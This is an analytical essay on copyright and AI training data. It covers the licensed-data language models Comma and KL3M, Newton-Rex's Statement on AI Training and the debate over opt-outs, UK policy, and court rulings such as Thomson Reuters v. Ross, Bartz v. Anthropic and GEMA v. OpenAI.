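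None of these models comes close to the most capable models. Qwen3 8B, which scored almost 14 points more than the better Comma model, was itself a small model when it came out in 2025. The leading models of late 2026 can complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, whereas each HumanEval problem requires a single function.

It is hard to tell how much of this gap is due to the restriction on data. Qwen3 8B was trained on 18 times as many tokens as the longer Comma run, so Kandpal and colleagues regard it only as a point of reference. But the restriction also makes it harder to train for longer. The filtered Common Pile contains only about 460 billion tokens, at the team's ratio of roughly four bytes per token. To reach 2 trillion, the researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, and they expected diminishing returns from this. The supply is growing,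 and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, but it is still tiny next to the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3 8B.

A rich developer could also buy licences for books, newspapers and magazines, which neither KL3M's nor Comma's developers did. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote a training dataset would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages. The leading laboratories spend that much on computing power, so the price alone doesn't make it impossible. Nobody has yet trained a large model this way, so the evidence shows that permitted text is enough for a useful language model, but not whether it is enough for a leading one.

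It is also unclear whether Comma could get a certificate. More than a fifth of its training mixture came from Wikimedia and Stack Exchange, whose licences require people to credit the authors and share adaptations on the same terms. Bommarito and colleagues excluded Wikipedia for this reason, after asking the Wikimedia Foundation and being told that a general notice to customers would not be enough. Comma's developers concede that tracing an answer back to its source texts is still a research problem. They also transcribed more than a million openly licensed YouTube videos with OpenAI's Whisper, which was trained on audio from the web. The transcripts make up less than 0.5% of the mixture, but a strict reviewer could treat them as synthetic data from an unlicensed model.

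### Music and images

The outlook is better for music and images, where developers can license large catalogues from a few owners. Openly licensed images are also plentiful. Kandpal and colleagues mention CommonCanvas, a collection of about 70 million Creative Commons images for training image generators. Music and image generators also don't need the factual knowledge that people expect from a chatbot.

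However, tests like Comma's are hard to find for licensed music and image models. Most of the evidence is commercial. Boomy's 18 million songs, for example, show that people use the product, but not how it compares with one trained on scraped recordings. 6 'P's in AI Pods compared nine certified music tools and chose Soundful, which offered 10 free downloads a month. Its writer expected the quality to be "good enough" for her soundtracks but hadn't yet tried it.

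## What does the Statement on AI Training demand, and how have courts and governments responded?

Fairly Trained's certificate is voluntary, so developers can ignore it and scrape their data. In October 2024, Newton-Rex went further with his Statement on AI Training, a one-sentence open letter. It calls "the unlicensed use of creative works for training generative AI" a "major, unjust threat" to creators' livelihoods and says this use "must not be permitted".

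### What the sentence leaves open

The sentence combines a prediction about income, a moral judgement and a demand for prohibition. A reader could accept the first two and still prefer a law that makes developers pay for the works they train on but doesn't let anyone refuse that use. The Statement is not an objection to generative AI as such, and any company with a Fairly Trained certificate could sign it.

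Newton-Rex didn't define his terms. The Statement refers to the livelihoods of "the people behind those works" but doesn't say whether a licence from their label or publisher is enough. Public-domain works are also literally unlicensed, though he presumably didn't mean them, since his own certificate accepts them. It isn't clear whether "creative works" include news reports, software or holiday photographs. The Statement makes no exception for academic research, although UK law has let researchers copy works for non-commercial computer analysis since 2014. It also doesn't say what should happen to existing models.

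The Statement's vagueness probably helped it attract signatures, because a novelist who never wants to license her books and a publisher who hopes to license thousands can both sign it.

### Who signed, and what the number means

The Statement had about 10,500 signatures when Newton-Rex published it. Complete Music Update's *1000+ music creators back statement* (2024) reported more than 15,000 signatures on 23 October, and Hyperallergic's *25K+ Artists Decry “Unlicensed Use of Creative Works” to Train AI* soon reported another 10,000. The total had passed 31,000 when the British Copyright Council joined, and it later exceeded 50,000.

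The signatories listed by The Art Newspaper (2024) include the artist Hans Haacke, the novelists Margaret Drabble and Kazuo Ishiguro, the actor Julianne Moore and all five members of Radiohead. Organisations also signed, including the Association of American Publishers (Publishers Weekly, 2024) and Penguin Random House, the world's largest trade publisher, which told its authors in *PRH Joins Worldwide Coalition Condemning Unlicensed Use of Creative Works* (2024). Musicians accounted for a little over 1,000 of the first 15,000 names, although most of the companies that Fairly Trained has certified make music.

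The number of signatories and the range of their fields show that opposition extends beyond a few litigants. The signatures can't be used to estimate what share of creators agree, because people chose whether to sign and those who disagreed had no opposing statement to sign. A publishing group and a single illustrator also each count as one signatory.

Surveys are better evidence of general opinion. Publishers Weekly reported that in his Washington speech, Newton-Rex cited one from the AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter regulation of AI. In that survey, 66% of respondents wanted companies to need permission even for data anyone can see online, and 74% favoured paying rights holders. But the respondents were members of the public, and a question about permission leaves out what a licensing rule might cost.

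### The case against opt-outs

Many governments have looked for a compromise between fair use and a full licensing rule. They usually consider an opt-out, which lets developers train on any work unless its rights holder objects. The European Union adopted this approach in 2019 for commercial text and data mining. Newton-Rex argues in his essay on opt-outs that it fails in practice.

Most opt-outs apply to a location. A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away from some or all of its pages. A photographer can do this on her own site, but not on the site of a newspaper that published her picture or a page where a fan reposted it. A songwriter has even less control, because his song may also be in other people's videos.

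The alternative is to attach the objection to the file itself, as metadata. But people can remove metadata, and many websites do so automatically when a user uploads a picture. A screenshot or new recording of the work doesn't include the original file's metadata.

Even a technically perfect opt-out would depend on people hearing about it. Newton-Rex argues that most don't, and his main example is AudioSparx, where 10% opted out. Opting out also comes too late for existing models. Developers can leave a work out of the next training run, but they don't usually withdraw a model already trained on it, and they can't simply delete one song from its weights.

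These are strong objections to opt-outs as they exist. A central registry that recognised copies of a registered work would address the first two, though someone would have to build it and developers would have to use it. The problem of awareness is harder to solve because an opt-out treats everyone who doesn't respond as having consented, and most people won't respond.

### The cost of asking first

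Silence also counts against opt-in, because developers must leave out a work if its rights holder can't be found or never replies, even if the owner wouldn't have minded its use. Searching is also expensive. If a developer needs works from 5 million owners and spends $20 finding and contacting each one, it will spend $100 million before paying for any licences. A leading laboratory could afford this, but a university group or a startup could not.

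Researchers and small companies have presented their interests in court. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a US case about an AI search engine for lawyers, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), library associations and the Internet Archive filed a brief supporting the developer. A group of newer legal technology companies filed another, the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025).

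But small developers aren't all on one side. Copyhype (2026), a blog that favours strong copyright, describes a brief in which lawyers for AI startups that build on licensed content argued that "consent-based AI development is commercially viable". These startups would benefit if their competitors had to pay for content too. Libraries also have mixed interests, since AI companies' bots are overloading some university collections and discouraging libraries from putting more material online.

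Aggregators can make it easier to ask for permission. Copyhype mentions one deal that gives AI applications access, through a single platform, to content from Newstex, which licenses more than 1,600 publications. This works for professional publishers but much less well for forum posts and family photographs.

A country can accommodate researchers without adopting an opt-out system for everyone. It can let them copy works freely for non-commercial purposes and still require commercial developers to get permission. Britain does roughly this. Small commercial developers are harder to accommodate. A collective licence would help them by letting one organisation grant permission for a whole class of works and distribute the fees. But if the licence also covered people who never joined, it would be another opt-out system.

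### The silent album and UK policy

In December 2024, the UK government proposed a text and data mining exception that would cover commercial AI training, with an opt-out for rights holders and a duty on developers to be more open about their data. This was its preferred option of several. The government conceded in its consultation paper that robots.txt doesn't give rights holders the detailed control many of them want.

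Newton-Rex organised a protest album, *Is This What We Want?*, which came out on 25 February 2025, the day the consultation closed. It credits more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox. The 12 tracks are recordings of empty studios and performance spaces, which represent what the musicians feared the policy would do to their work. Together, the track titles read "The British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To Benefit AI Companies". The profits went to the charity Help Musicians.

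The album's slogan calls the proposal "theft" without mentioning its opt-out. That is fair only if opt-outs don't work, so the slogan depends on the arguments in Newton-Rex's essay.

The dispute then moved to Parliament, where Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the House of Lords, led several attempts to add a transparency duty to a data bill so that rights holders could find out which works developers had used. The government resisted, and the Data (Use and Access) Act passed in June 2025 without the duty. Instead, the Act required ministers to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months.

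In December 2025 the government published early results from the consultation. Among people who used the online form, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and only 3% supported the government's preferred option, the opt-out. Like the Statement's signatories, these respondents chose to take part, but the consultation also let people register disagreement. In its March 2026 report, the government said it no longer preferred the opt-out or any other option. It did not adopt the licensing rule that most respondents wanted, so the existing law stayed in place.

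That is a partial victory for Newton-Rex. Commercial developers still can't rely on a copyright exception when they train in Britain, but they don't have to disclose what they trained on, and they can train elsewhere. The issue is also unsettled in other countries. In October 2026, global music companies were attacking a new Australian government plan on AI and copyright as "legitimising larceny", according to Copyhype.

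### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The United States has left the question to its courts, and the first appeals court to answer it ruled against the developer, Ross Intelligence. Ross built an AI search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Its rival Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each opinion.

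In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes the copying. Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages that answered it well or badly. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. Ross's model learned from the memos which passages suit which questions, but its users never saw a headnote.

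A trial judge left fair use to a jury in 2023, but he changed his mind in February 2025 and ruled for Thomson Reuters against Ross on 2,243 headnotes. The Third Circuit Court of Appeals agreed with him on 29 September 2026. Brinsa (2026) explains the reasoning in detail in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. The court found the use "minimally transformative, at best", because both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. Ross could have written its questions from some 10 million court opinions that nobody owns, but it used the headnotes because they were easier. The court ruled that this didn't justify copying them.

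On market harm, the court focused mainly on substitution. Ross had advertised its product against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. The judges also considered lost licensing. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that they found the market for headnotes as training data was "rapidly developing", even though Thomson Reuters had so far used the headnotes only for its own AI products.

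Mills's headline goes further than the ruling, which did not hold that a licensing market always defeats fair use. The case involved a direct competitor, and the court stressed that Ross's system was not generative. Rights holders still see an opening, as Madigan (2026) argued in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents them. By contrast, Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use.

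The reasoning about ease could matter to Newton-Rex, because scraping is harder to defend as necessary if developers can make a competitive model from permitted data. But the free court opinions were a full replacement for what Ross took, and no permitted collection of text has yet fully replaced what a leading language model is trained on.

### Two judges on generative AI

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other in cases about generative models. Both found for the developer on training but disagreed on the reasoning.

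In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude models was highly transformative and therefore fair use. The company had bought and scanned some of the books and downloaded more than seven million from pirate libraries. Alsup found that the scanning was also fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. He compared the authors' claim of market harm to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. He wrote that copyright law neither protects authors from that kind of competition nor entitles them to a market for training licences.

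Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The court gave final approval in July 2026, and Mills reports that Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files.

The settlement is large, but it doesn't license future training. Under Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic could have avoided the piracy claims without any author's consent by buying and scanning one second-hand copy of each book. Anthropic therefore paid for how it obtained the books, which doesn't resolve Newton-Rex's complaint about training.

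In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled against 13 authors whose books Meta had used to train its Llama models. He rejected their claim about lost sales because Llama could not reproduce more than 50 words from any of their books, and their claim about lost licensing because it was circular. But he thought market dilution by competing works would often defeat fair use, and that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. These authors lost because they had hardly raised the dilution argument and had offered no real evidence for it.

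Chhabria also criticised Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, arguing that teaching a child to write is nothing like making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works. Newton-Rex had made much the same point about scale when he launched Fairly Trained.

| Case | Lost sales | Lost licensing | Market dilution | Was training fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (appeal) | Yes, Ross built a substitute for Westlaw | Yes, a market was developing | Not at issue | No |
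| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | None from training | Authors have no right to this market | Rejected | Yes |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* | None shown | Rejected as circular | Could be decisive, but no evidence | Yes, on this record |

The Third Circuit thus accepted a kind of harm that both San Francisco judges had rejected. Its decision doesn't bind courts in California, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) points out that the two 2025 rulings depended on the facts of each case.

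The next major test is the New York litigation by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. By early November 2026, outside groups had filed more than 50 briefs, according to Copyhype. The publishers' brief quotes a Microsoft employee who concluded that some authors could no longer sell their books because AI-generated ones had replaced them. This is the sort of evidence that Chhabria found missing, though one employee's opinion is weaker than sales data. New York's federal appeals court also ruled in 1994, in a case about photocopied journal articles, that lost licensing fees can count as market harm. The New York authors may therefore be able to argue market harm in two ways that failed in San Francisco.

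### Germany and Britain on what a model contains

Two European rulings from November 2025 depended on whether a trained model contains copies of the works it learned from, and the judges reached different conclusions. European judges don't apply the four fair use factors.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court concluded that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. The text and data mining exception didn't apply, because it covers copies made to analyse works, and a model that retains the lyrics goes beyond analysis. The court didn't say that all unlicensed training is illegal. OpenAI disagreed with the judgment, which was open to appeal.

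A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion about Stability AI's Stable Diffusion. Getty Images dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. It argued instead that Stability AI had imported an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available there. The judge held that a model can't be such a copy if it doesn't store any of the pictures. She found only limited trade mark infringement, from images that reproduced Getty's watermarks. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point.

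The rulings differ largely because the German court had lyrics that the model could repeat, while both sides in the English case agreed that the model's weights didn't store the pictures. But the English ruling also shows that a developer can avoid any national licensing rule by training abroad, where the rule doesn't apply, and selling the finished model at home.

### The record companies' deals with Udio and Suno

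Suno and Udio make complete songs from written prompts. Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued both in June 2024 for training on their recordings. Suno told the court that its training data included essentially every music file of reasonable quality on the open internet, and argued that this was fair use.

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno the following month. The settlements included licences. Udio agreed to launch a new service, trained on licensed music, that would keep users' creations on its own platform. Suno promised to replace its existing models with licensed ones. Universal and Sony did not join Warner's settlement with Suno at the time.

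These deals could let future Udio and Suno models meet Fairly Trained's standard, because a label that controls a recording can usually license it, but much depends on how the companies build those models. If a company trained its old model further on licensed songs, the result would still use what the old model had learned from unlicensed ones, so it should fail. The labels also accepted payment for earlier training they had never permitted, whereas Newton-Rex asks for consent before training.

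Whether artists were asked depends on the deal. Universal said its artists could choose whether to take part in the Udio service. Warner promised artists and songwriters control over whether their names, likenesses, voices and compositions appear in new AI-generated music on Suno, but it did not list recordings. Control over what appears in new music also doesn't necessarily let artists keep their existing songs out of the training data.

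Musicians without a major label had no part in these negotiations. In June 2025 the country singer Tony Justice filed proposed class actions against both companies on behalf of independent artists, whose songs the major labels could not license.
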